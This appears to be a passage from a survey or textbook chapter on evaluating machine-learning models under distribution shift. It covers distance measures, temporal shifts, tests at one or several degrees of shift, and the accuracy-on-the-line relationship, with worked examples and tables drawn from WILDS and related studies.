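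Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages and $\mathcal H$ is the space that contains the lists. According to *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, a value of 0 indicates identical distributions. This is true only for some kernels, because the kernel determines which differences the MMD measures. The simplest kernel compares only the means of the original inputs. The cubic kernel in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) compares means, spreads and asymmetries, so two samples that differ only in how often extreme values occur could have an MMD of zero.

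Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The version called Wasserstein-2 uses squared distances:

$$W_2^2(P,Q)=\min\ \mathbb E\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing inputs $X$ from $P$ with inputs $Y$ from $Q$. This assumes that the distance between two inputs is meaningful, which is rarely true of raw images. Sliding a photo a few pixels to one side changes many of its pixel values but not the animal in it.

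For this reason, testers often measure distances between a model's features instead. *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) proposes calculating the Wasserstein distance for the output of each filter (a unit that responds to a particular visual pattern) in a network, then averaging over all the filters. The average weights every filter equally, even those that hardly affect the prediction. The result also depends on the model, so two networks can give different distances for the same pair of hospitals.

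Sampling noise affects all of these measures and can hide small shifts, as *APEX* (2026) explains for measures of image quality. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent features with variance 1, and a tester compares two samples of 1,000 images from the same hospital. The expected squared distance between their means is $2\times2{,}048/1{,}000\approx4.1$, so the samples appear to be about 2 units apart even though nothing has shifted. The tester can subtract this expected value, but the remaining random variation would still hide a true distance much smaller than 0.5. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, which makes the noise larger.

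### Equal distances, unequal harm

A small example shows why a distance between inputs can fail to predict a loss of accuracy. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has two features. The first, $x_1$, is normal with mean $y$ and variance 1, and the second, $x_2$, is independent noise with variance 1. The classifier predicts the sign of $x_1$, so it is correct with probability $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

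If all the data move by 1 along $x_2$, the predictions don't change, because the classifier ignores $x_2$. If the data move by 1 along $x_1$ instead, the positive examples have mean 2 and the negative ones have mean 0, right on the decision boundary. The accuracy becomes

$$\tfrac12\Phi(2)+\tfrac12\Phi(0)=\tfrac12(0.977+0.5)=73.9\%.$$

The Wasserstein-2 distance is 1 in both cases. Moving every point by 1 gives an average squared distance of 1, and no pairing can give a smaller average, because the means are 1 apart.

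| Change | Wasserstein-2 distance | Error of the best domain classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 84.1% |
| Move by 1 along $x_2$ | 1 | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| Move by 1 along $x_1$ | 1 | 37.9% | 73.9% |
| Swap all the labels | 0 | 50% | 15.9% |

The domain classifier does worse than the Wasserstein distance here because it ranks the harmless shift as larger than the harmful one. The $x_1$ values are more spread out, since they include both classes, so a move of 1 is harder to detect along $x_1$ than along $x_2$. The last row shows pure concept shift, where the inputs stay the same and only the rule that links them to labels changes, so no distance between inputs can detect it.

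If the distance is measured only in $x_1$, the feature that the classifier uses, the move along $x_2$ has distance 0, as it should. But this distance still doesn't measure whether a shift makes the task harder or easier. If the two classes move apart so that $x_1$ has mean $2y$, the Wasserstein-2 distance is between 0.8 and 1, but accuracy rises to 97.7%.

*The Change that Matters in Discourse Parsing* (2022) explains why this happens. Statisticians designed most of these measures to test whether two samples differ, not to predict how many more errors a classifier will make, and most of the calculations don't involve the classifier.

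### How well distances predict a loss of accuracy

Distances may predict accuracy better on real shifts than in this example, but that has to be tested. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested it in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), using a range of networks trained on ImageNet. They artificially corrupted images, learned how each distance related to the loss of accuracy, and used that relationship to predict accuracy on natural shifts, such as from photographs to sketches or video frames.

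| Basis for the prediction | Average error on natural shifts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy doesn't fall | 23 |
| MMD | 10.0 |
| The model's average confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 |

Domain classifiers did not predict accuracy significantly better than assuming it would not drop. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of features, predicted accuracy on new artificial corruptions with an average error of 3.9 points, and no other method did better. On natural shifts, it did worse than using the model's confidence as the estimate, so testing it only on artificial shifts would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

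The best method, difference of confidences, measures how much a model's average confidence falls from familiar data to new data, rather than a distance between inputs. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. This method can also fail. In the example above, a classifier with accurate probabilities has an average confidence of 84.1% on the original data. After the harmful move along $x_1$, its confidence rises to about 86% while its accuracy falls to 73.9%. Guillory and colleagues found a similar weakness in practice. The method's predictions were off by 39 points on average on a dataset whose creators had chosen photographs that a model misclassified.

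Results on newer models are mixed. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) found that distances between domains predicted performance better when only the domain changed and the task and network stayed the same. This is encouraging for a tester who wants to rank several hospitals for one classifier. But *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, found that detectors tended to lose less performance on language models whose text was farther from the detectors' training text, the reverse of what its researchers expected. This was true for all three distances they used, including Wasserstein-2.

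Son and colleagues scored 33 datasets by how unlike ImageNet they were and compared the scores with CLIP's performance after training on ImageNet. A score based on the images had almost no correlation with performance (−0.10). A score based on how strongly CLIP associated the images with class names from outside ImageNet had a much stronger correlation (−0.61), and the average of the two had the strongest (−0.76). Much of the predictive power therefore came from changes in what the model had to recognize rather than in how the images looked. In Camelyon17 and most of the other WILDS datasets, the possible labels stay the same, so such a score would be less useful.

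For tabular data, Gardner and colleagues found that the change in label frequencies correlated with the loss of accuracy (0.71), while their measures of covariate shift and concept shift had no clear relationship with it. The four tasks with the largest label shifts also had the four largest losses, between 11 and 34 points, so they probably account for much of the correlation. Measuring a change in label frequencies also normally requires labels from the new domain, and a tester who has those can measure accuracy directly.

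### The drop as its own measure

The degree of a shift has to be measured separately from the loss of accuracy it causes, which is usually what testers care about. If a 20-point drop defined a severe shift and a 2-point drop a mild one, it would be true by definition that accuracy falls as the shift gets stronger. Testers could never find a model that withstands a severe shift, because any shift it withstood would count as mild.

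If the drop in performance were the measure of a shift's degree, the degree would also depend on choices unrelated to the shift, such as how researchers select the final model. On Camelyon17, the drop is 10 points larger if they use ID rather than OOD validation data to select it. The hospitals and the training patches are the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to call one shift more severe.

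A tester can reduce the circularity by using one group of models to rank the shifts and a different group for the test. The second group's results could then, in principle, produce a different ranking. But models that share an architecture or pre-training data tend to share weaknesses, so the two groups should differ as much as possible. Even then, the ranking shows only how hard each test domain was for the first group, not what changed between the domains, which a hospital would need to know to judge where its own slides fall.

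Choosing a distance can bring back the same circularity. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) compared several distances, including Wasserstein distance, on images of plankton. It found that the Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability two distributions give to each value, tracked the drop in performance best. But anyone who picks a distance because it matches the observed drops needs to check it on new data before using it to explain those drops.

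### Time as a scale

Time seems to avoid most of these problems. Years have an order and a unit, many datasets record them, and nobody has to look at a model's accuracy to know that 2017 came after 2016. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, used time to build a benchmark of six tasks in which models train on earlier data and predict later data. Standard training gave these results:

| Task | Training period | Test period | ID score | OOD score |
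|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook portrait | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image (FMoW-Time) | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Whether a patient returns to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Whether a patient dies in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
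| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The scores are accuracies, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their summary, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the ID scores. The main text of *Wild-Time* also gives 2015 as the end of FMoW-Time's training period, but the image counts in its appendix match 2012.

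A later test date doesn't always mean a stronger shift. On the satellite and hospital tasks, performance declined as the test data got further from the training period, and models also did best on headlines and paper titles from the first test year. But they did better on yearbook portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, which are ten years closer to the training data. Perhaps hair and clothes in the 1990s looked more like those of earlier decades, although Yao and colleagues did not test this.

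Even when accuracy keeps falling over time, equal gaps in time can correspond to unequal shifts. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues reported the model's average accuracy for 2016–2017 combined (53.0%) and for 2017 alone (48.1%). Given the number of images from each year, these figures imply an accuracy of about 54.9% in 2016, so accuracy fell by nearly 7 points in one year. Accuracy on images from 2013 to 2015, however, was only 1.7 points lower than on comparable images from before 2013.

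Some of that fall occurred because the 2017 images were harder for any model. A model trained partly on later images scored 54.3% on 2017, and the published averages imply that it scored about 58.6% on 2016. Subtracting the original model's scores puts the effect of the shift at 3.7 points in 2016 and 6.2 points in 2017, so it still grew by about two-thirds in one year. *Wild-Time*'s definition of a shift over time allows such unevenness because it doesn't require the data to change between consecutive time steps.

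Yao and colleagues' benchmark probably makes shifts over time look more orderly than they are. They wanted gradual shifts with a clear loss of performance, so they left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where performance fell suddenly in 2017. They also left out a weather dataset, where a model trained only on earlier months scored 46.1%, close to the 47.6% of a model trained on some of the later months. For the datasets they kept, they tried several dates for dividing training from test data and chose the one with the largest drop in performance.

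Dates can also be too coarse. To protect patients' privacy, the hospital records give only a three-year period for each admission, which leaves two test periods and therefore two degrees of shift.

*Wild-Time* includes another evaluation that makes better use of the dates, in which researchers update the model at each time step and test it on the next few steps. Averaging over many starting years gives the model's typical accuracy one year ahead, two years ahead and so on, without letting a single unusual year dominate the result. But tests further ahead also tend to use later data, which may be harder for any model, so testers still need a comparison model trained on data from those later years.

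## What a test at one degree of shift can show

If a tester could vary the degree of a shift, they could plot a model's accuracy as a curve against that degree. A WILDS dataset supplies only two points on the curve, the ID score at no shift and the OOD score at whatever degree of shift the test domains have. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, point out that very different curves can pass through the same two points. Of two models with the same ID and OOD scores, one might lose accuracy steadily as the shift grows, while the other might keep its full accuracy until just before the tested degree and then drop sharply. The second model would be more accurate under milder shifts and might be much less accurate under stronger ones.

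Let $a(d)$ be a model's accuracy at degree $d$, and let $t$ be the tested degree. If accuracy never rises as the shift grows, the two scores limit what can happen in between:

$$a(t)\le a(d)\le a(0)\quad\text{for }0<d<t.$$

For the 2021 Camelyon17 model, this means an accuracy anywhere between 70.3% and 93.2% under a milder shift of the same kind, and at most 70.3% under a stronger one.

The limits that ID and OOD scores set on accuracy at milder shifts are too wide for most comparisons. A tester can be sure that model A beats model B at every milder degree only if A's OOD score exceeds B's ID score. Otherwise, A's accuracy could drop to its OOD score under a slight shift while B's stays near its ID score almost up to the tested degree. The 2021 Camelyon17 results are far from meeting this condition, since no method's OOD score came close to ERM's ID score. The limits also fail when accuracy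 rises as a shift grows, as it did for some later years of the yearbook portraits.

### An experiment with eleven degrees

Li and colleagues tested whether real networks produce such different curves. They treated the degree as a ranking within one kind of shift, with 0 for unaltered images and higher numbers for stronger shifts. They made three datasets by altering standard collections of small images:

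| Dataset | Original images | Alteration | Shifted degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMNIST | Handwritten digits | Random noise, with a standard deviation that rises by 0.08 per degree (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | 10 |
| RotatedMNIST | Handwritten digits | Rotation by 10° per degree | 8 |
| LowLightCIFAR10 | Photos of ten kinds of animals and vehicles | Darkening, plus the speckle that cameras produce in poor light | 10 |

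The main experiment compared ERM with more than 20 other algorithms, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Networks were trained on degrees 0 and 1 of the noise and low-light datasets and tested on all eleven degrees. The networks were a small convolutional network (CNN) with about 0.37 million parameters, EfficientNet-b0 with 5.3 million and ResNet-50 with 25 million. All started from random weights and trained without data augmentation.

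Li and colleagues tested whether success at one degree carries over to the next by training 20 versions of each algorithm with different starting weights and settings. They kept the three versions with the highest accuracy at degree 4 of NoisyMNIST and averaged their scores at degrees 4, 5 and 6. This selection uses labels from degree 4, which a developer with data from only degrees 0 and 1 would not have. It also raises the scores at degree 4 relative to those at degrees 5 and 6. But luck with the test images changes a score by only about half a point, because each test set has 10,000 images.

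### Two comparisons

The table shows average accuracies for two pairs of algorithms, with the spread among the three selected models. Spectral Decoupling penalizes large network outputs, CAD discourages features that reveal which domain an image comes from, and Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

| Network | Algorithm | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 5.5 | 54.8 ± 14.6 |
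| ResNet-50 | Spectral Decoupling | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 2.1 | 76.5 ± 6.0 |
| CNN | CAD | 94.1 ± 1.0 | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 58.6 ± 4.0 |
| CNN | Mixup | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 69.2 ± 1.9 |

With ResNet-50, ERM and Spectral Decoupling are almost equal in a test at degree 4, but Spectral Decoupling leads by 21.7 points at degree 6. With the CNN, CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at degree 4 but trails it by 5.4 at degree 5 and 10.6 at degree 6.

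The spreads make some of these differences uncertain. If they are standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of a difference between two averages of three models is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}.$$

CAD's lead at degree 4 is about 1.4 standard errors, so the two algorithms may be tied there. Mixup's lead is about 2.4 standard errors at degree 5 and 4.1 at degree 6. Spectral Decoupling's lead at degree 6 is large but only about 2.4 standard errors, because the three ERM models differ so much. These figures are rough, since the three models are the best of 20 rather than a random sample. The safest conclusion is that algorithms nearly tied at degree 4 differed greatly at degree 6.

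Which algorithm a developer should prefer depends on the mix of degrees the model will meet in use. Taking the averages at face value, suppose a share $p$ of the images has noise of degree 4 and the rest has noise of degree 5. CAD is the better choice only if

$$0.9\,p>5.4\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 86%.

Li and colleagues list these scores for nine algorithms, which make 36 pairs, and most pairs kept the same order as the degree of shift changed. With the CNN, 2 pairs are in a different order at degree 5 than at degree 4, and 4 pairs are in a different order at degree 6 than at degree 4. With ResNet-50, the counts are 3 and 6. Changing the network had a much larger effect. At degree 4, 25 of the 36 pairs are in a different order with ResNet-50 than with the CNN. In this experiment, the ranking at degree 4 was a fairly good guide to the ranking at degree 6 for the same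 network, but a poor guide to the size of the gaps.

Li and colleagues also examined which parts of an image influenced predictions. An ERM model relied on small local details, while a CAD model relied more on the overall shape of the digit. Local details predict the digit very well until noise obscures them, which would explain why accuracy can stay high over several degrees and then fall quickly. Training on more degrees reduced the differences between models, but slowly.

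### From strong shifts to mild ones

Training on the most severe data available might avoid the problem. Li and colleagues tested this by training networks with ERM on unaltered images plus images from one other degree of shift. This worked on NoisyMNIST, where networks trained on strong noise were also more robust to milder noise. The result suggests that the sharp falls in the earlier experiment happened because the noise was unfamiliar, not because the digits had become illegible.

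On RotatedMNIST, training on the strongest rotation did not reliably protect against smaller ones. At the mildest rotations, it could make a network less accurate than training on upright digits alone. On LowLightCIFAR10, training on degree 5 protected against milder degrees, but training on degree 10 lowered accuracy at milder degrees and even on the original photos.

The difference between noise and rotation probably comes from what a network has to learn. Features that survive strong noise, such as the overall shape of a digit, also work under weaker noise. A network can learn upright digits and digits turned by 80° as two separate sets of patterns, neither of which fits a digit turned by 30°. But these networks had trained on the severe shift, so the result doesn't show that a model that performs well under an unfamiliar severe shift is likely to fail on a milder one.

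Larger language models show a similar limit when the data is ordered by difficulty. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) divided the questions in each of six test collections into ten groups by difficulty, which they estimated from the answers of thousands of language models. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. The benefit of training shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made a 14-billion-parameter model worse on easy ones than it had been before training. This is another reason not to assume that severe training examples cover the mild cases, although difficulty is not the same as a shift between hospitals or cameras.

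### Pre-trained networks

Li and colleagues also tested whether large-scale pre-training makes the curves less steep. They used the 2021 CLIP networks and networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features, a method called linear probing.

CLIP with a ResNet-50 and a classifier trained on clean digits scored 98.1% on clean digits but only 55.4% at the first degree of noise. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same digits lost far less accuracy, and the gap between the two grew by more than 40 points in that single step. CLIP did much better on rotated digits, scoring 96.6% at 10°. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise was very rare in CLIP's training data. Adding digits from degree 1 to the classifier's training data raised CLIP's accuracy at that degree to 95.9%, so CLIP's features contained the necessary information,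 but the classifier trained only on clean digits did not use it.

These results also contain a clearer reversal than the one between CAD and Mixup. Here both classifiers trained on degrees 0 and 1, with no selection at the degrees shown:

| Degree of noise | ImageNet features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 95.9 ± 0.2 |
| 2 | 90.2 ± 0.7 | 86.3 ± 0.7 |
| 3 | 62.9 ± 2.0 | 63.0 ± 2.1 |
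| 4 | 33.1 ± 1.7 | 41.2 ± 2.4 |
| 5 | 20.1 ± 1.9 | 26.2 ± 1.2 |

The ImageNet features were better at degree 2 and the CLIP features at degree 4, both by more than four standard errors. With a different architecture, ViT-B/32, the two sets of features were practically tied at degree 1, and the ImageNet features led at degrees 2 to 5.

A single degree can also hide a difference on both sides of it. Li and colleagues used photos of 15 kinds of birds and reduced their resolution in steps. With ViT-B/32 and classifiers trained on the original photos, ImageNet features led CLIP features by 4.0 points on those photos and by 5.7 points at degree 10. At degree 5 the scores were 88.4% and 88.3%. A test at degree 5 alone would suggest that the two networks are equally good. The comparison favours the ImageNet networks in one respect, because the bird photos come from ImageNet and were part of their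 pre-training.

### How often the order changes

Li and colleagues ran these experiments on small collections of images that they altered themselves. The experiments show that the better of two models can change with the degree of shift, but not how often this happens in WILDS, where a new hospital changes several things at once. Adding noise to a digit destroys information in a simpler, more orderly way. The ranking of methods reverses between Camelyon17's validation and test hospitals, which is consistent with their argument. But the validation scores were nearly tied, and nobody has independently measured which hospital differs more from the training hospitals.

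Road traffic provides some evidence on natural shifts. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, ranked six or seven forecasting models on familiar conditions and again after a shift. They tested three shifts in each of three datasets: from weekdays to weekends, from rush hour to quieter hours, and from one set of road sensors to another. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's rank correlation,

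$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

For eight of the nine shifts, $\tau$ was at least 0.867, which means that at most one pair of models changed places in each. For the weekend shift in the LargeST-SD dataset, $\tau$ was 0.333 because 5 of the 15 pairs changed places. Reversals were uncommon overall (8 of 171 pairs), but five of the eight occurred in the weekend shift. By the usual distance measures, the weekend shift was the smallest of the three in its dataset.

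Even the weekend score combined two very different results. The average error of Chronos-2, a large pre-trained forecasting model, was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Bishi and colleagues compared familiar conditions with shifted ones rather than two degrees of the same shift, and some of the competing models had been trained on weekend data. Their results therefore give only a rough idea of how often a WILDS ranking would change at another degree of shift.

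Tests on larger models that work with images and text give mixed results. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on questions about images altered in 42 ways, at three strengths. On one set of 869 questions, mild glass blur, which makes an image look as if seen through textured glass, lowered average accuracy by 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Stronger glass blur did less harm than mild glass blur, so an alteration that looks more severe to a person can be easier for a model to handle.

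Which model was more robust also depended on the strength of the alterations. Under mild alterations, Molmo2-8B lost at most 6.3 points and InternVL3.5-4B at most 10.8. Across all alterations and strengths, the worst loss was 33.9 points for Molmo2-8B and 30.5 for InternVL3.5-4B. InternVL3.5-4B therefore did slightly better on that measure, though the difference is small for a test of this size.

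Saxena and colleagues report that many alterations did not become steadily more harmful as their strength increased. Some of these results are probably due to chance, because they count any decrease in harm, even a difference of one question. They argue that fixed random seeds rule out sampling variation, but the seeds fix only the alterations, and the questions are still a sample.

Other recent results differ on whether a finding at one degree of change holds at another. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that a new training method improved one model's scores on all 11 benchmarks under four types of image corruption, at both moderate and high severity. In *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025), the ranking of two models that match images with captions reverses. The paper measures how often a model responds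 correctly when the meaning of a caption changes. For medium changes, the rate was 0.42 for SigLIP and 0.68 for SigLIP2. For strong changes, it was 0.76 for SigLIP and 0.12 for SigLIP2. The degree here is the strength of an edit to a caption, not the distance between two sources of data.

The choice of test cases can hide irregularities in how harm grows with the severity of a shift. *INCONVENIENT* excludes training sets in which a stronger change did no more harm than an existing set. This avoids redundant tests, but the remaining cases will make harm appear to grow more steadily with severity than it does. Among benchmarks with generated images, rankings changed with the degree of shift in CNS-Bench, while accuracy fell almost linearly in Control+Shift. Rankings also changed when researchers altered data from WILDS.

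The kind of shift matters as well as its degree. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles et al., 2022) found that the best methods differed between datasets and between shifts. Testing one kind of shift at many degrees would therefore not show which method is best for another kind.

### Claims that a fixed-degree score supports

A score at one degree of shift is direct evidence of how a model performs on data like the test data, and a single bad result can refute a claim that the model works everywhere. Claims about other degrees need either more measurements or an assumption about how performance changes with the degree of shift.

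| Claim | Does a score at one degree support it? |
|---|---|
| The model has about this accuracy on data like the test data | Yes |
| The model does badly in at least one new domain | Yes, if the score is low |
| The shift caused the drop in accuracy | Only with a comparison model that has trained on data from the test domains |
| Method A beats method B at this degree | Yes, with enough training runs |
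| Method A beats method B at every milder degree | Only if A's OOD score exceeds B's ID score and accuracy never rises as the shift grows |
| Method A beats method B at stronger degrees | No |
| The model tolerates shifts up to a certain degree | Only up to the tested degree, and only if accuracy never rises as the shift grows |

An average over many test domains supports a somewhat broader claim. The 48 test cameras in iWildCam probably differ from the training cameras by different amounts, so the average covers a range of degrees of shift, though nobody has measured them. But two models with the same average could fail at different cameras, and someone planning to install a single camera needs to know which conditions cause the failures.

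## What in-distribution accuracy says about accuracy under shift

Testers usually have plenty of in-distribution data, but often no labelled data from the places where a model will be used. If the models that do best in distribution also do best out of distribution, testers can choose between them without labels from the new hospital or camera. This works on many datasets, but researchers disagree about whether that shows a strength of the models or a weakness of the datasets.

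### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each shift, they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The points often lay close to a straight line, especially after a probit transform of both accuracies. This transform is $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted line is

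$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+b,$$

with the slope $a$ and offset $b$ estimated from the models' scores. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit. Miller and colleagues studied three WILDS datasets:

| Dataset | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
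| iWildCam, trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17 | Various | No precise line |

On FMoW, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data kept it on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, and so did pre-training on ImageNet. On iWildCam, the pre-trained models followed a different line from the others. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals and objects from more angles than the training cameras do, which would help with images from a new camera but not with satellite images, since those are all taken from above.

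On Camelyon17, by contrast, models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. The scatter remained after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds can't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation reduced the scatter considerably. Another possible cause is the similarity between patches from the same hospital. When Miller and colleagues simulated this similarity with near-copies of ordinary photos, repetition in the test set increased the scatter much more than repetition in the training set.

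A tester on FMoW could therefore choose a model by its ID accuracy and lose little OOD accuracy, but on Camelyon17 this would be risky. Even a perfect linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy isn't enough to predict how accurate the chosen model will be under shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues) points out that estimating OOD accuracy from this relationship still requires labelled OOD data.

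### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theoretical case in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ has $d$ features, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1, so its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$.

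Now suppose the shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

With many features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any $\theta$ chosen without knowledge of that direction. For $d=100{,}000$, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers lie close to one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

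This explanation depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If $\Delta$ is a direction that some classifiers rely on heavily and others ignore, the last term differs between them, and their accuracies may no longer fall on a line.

### Effective robustness

The line also provides a baseline for judging new methods. Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy:

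$$A_{\text{OOD}}-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}})+b\big).$$

Suppose standard training gives a line with $a=0.9$ and $b=-0.5$. The line predicts 74.3% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If a new method produces a model with the same ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy, its effective robustness is 5.7 points. A model from another method might reach 95% ID accuracy and 83.7% OOD accuracy. It is more accurate in both settings, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 83.7% OOD accuracy at 95% ID accuracy.

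High effective robustness isn't always desirable. Miller and colleagues note that a model on the line can rise above it by answering some questions at random. If the 95% model in this example guessed half the time, its accuracies would fall to 52.5% ID and 46.8% OOD. The line predicts only 32.9% OOD at that ID accuracy, so this much worse model would have an effective robustness of about 14 points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracies alongside effective robustness.

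### What a line may fail to test

Spurious correlations raise ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the test sets never change these correlations in a way that would do harm, so these lines don't show that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice.

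Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model built to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube instead. It would still do well at another hospital where most such patients have tubes, but the undiagnosed patients who need it most are the ones it would fail on.

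Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark well specified for this purpose if its shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. To meet this condition, according to a 2024 workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlation must either reverse out of distribution or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

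A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Let the label be $y=\pm1$, and give each X-ray two independent measurements with variance 1, one of the lung and one of the tube. The lung measurement has mean $y$ everywhere. The tube measurement has mean $y$ in training and $my$ in the test set, so $m$ is the strength of the spurious correlation there. A classifier that uses only the lung is right 84.1% of the time in both settings. A classifier that adds the two measurements has an ID accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt2)=92.1\%$ and an OOD accuracy of

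$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+m}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

| Strength of the tube correlation in the test set, $m$ | Lung only | Lung and tube |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.6 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| 0.41 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0 (no correlation) | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1 | 50.0 |

At $m=0.6$, the shift lowers the accuracy of the classifier that uses the tube by 5 points. That classifier still has the higher OOD accuracy, so the test would favor the reliance on tubes that it should detect. The classifier with the higher ID accuracy has the lower OOD accuracy only when $m$ falls below about 0.41. This is why Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues treat a strong positive relationship between ID and OOD accuracy as a warning sign.

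The warning is less conclusive if all the models rely on the spurious feature to the same extent. Suppose every classifier adds the two measurements, but some also add random noise, which makes them less accurate both ID and OOD. At $m=0$, each classifier's transformed OOD accuracy is exactly half its transformed ID accuracy. The points therefore lie on a perfect rising line, even though losing the correlation has hurt every classifier that does better than chance. Hundreds of networks trained in the standard way on the same images could behave somewhat like this. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, used a more diverse selection of models than earlier work and found that higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy in some real data.

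Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that few meet this condition, because most still had accuracy on the line. They suggest finding better datasets by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations. Colored MNIST meets the condition by design, because the link between a digit's colour and its label reverses between training and testing. Judging by Miller and colleagues' results, FMoW does not meet it, and neither does iWildCam with pre-trained models. It is unclear whether Camelyon17 does, because its results are too scattered to form a precise line, but scatter is not evidence that a spurious correlation has reversed.

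A dataset that fails this check can still be useful. FMoW, for example, measures accuracy on later satellite images. Calling a dataset "misspecified" means only that a high score on it is poor evidence of robustness to spurious correlations.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Average accuracy can also fail to reveal a harmful correlation that is present in the test set. Suppose model A is 90% accurate on ordinary photos and 40% accurate on infrared ones, while model B is 75% and 55% accurate. If 30% of the test photos are infrared, A has the higher overall accuracy, 75% to 69%, but B would have the higher accuracy if more than half were infrared.

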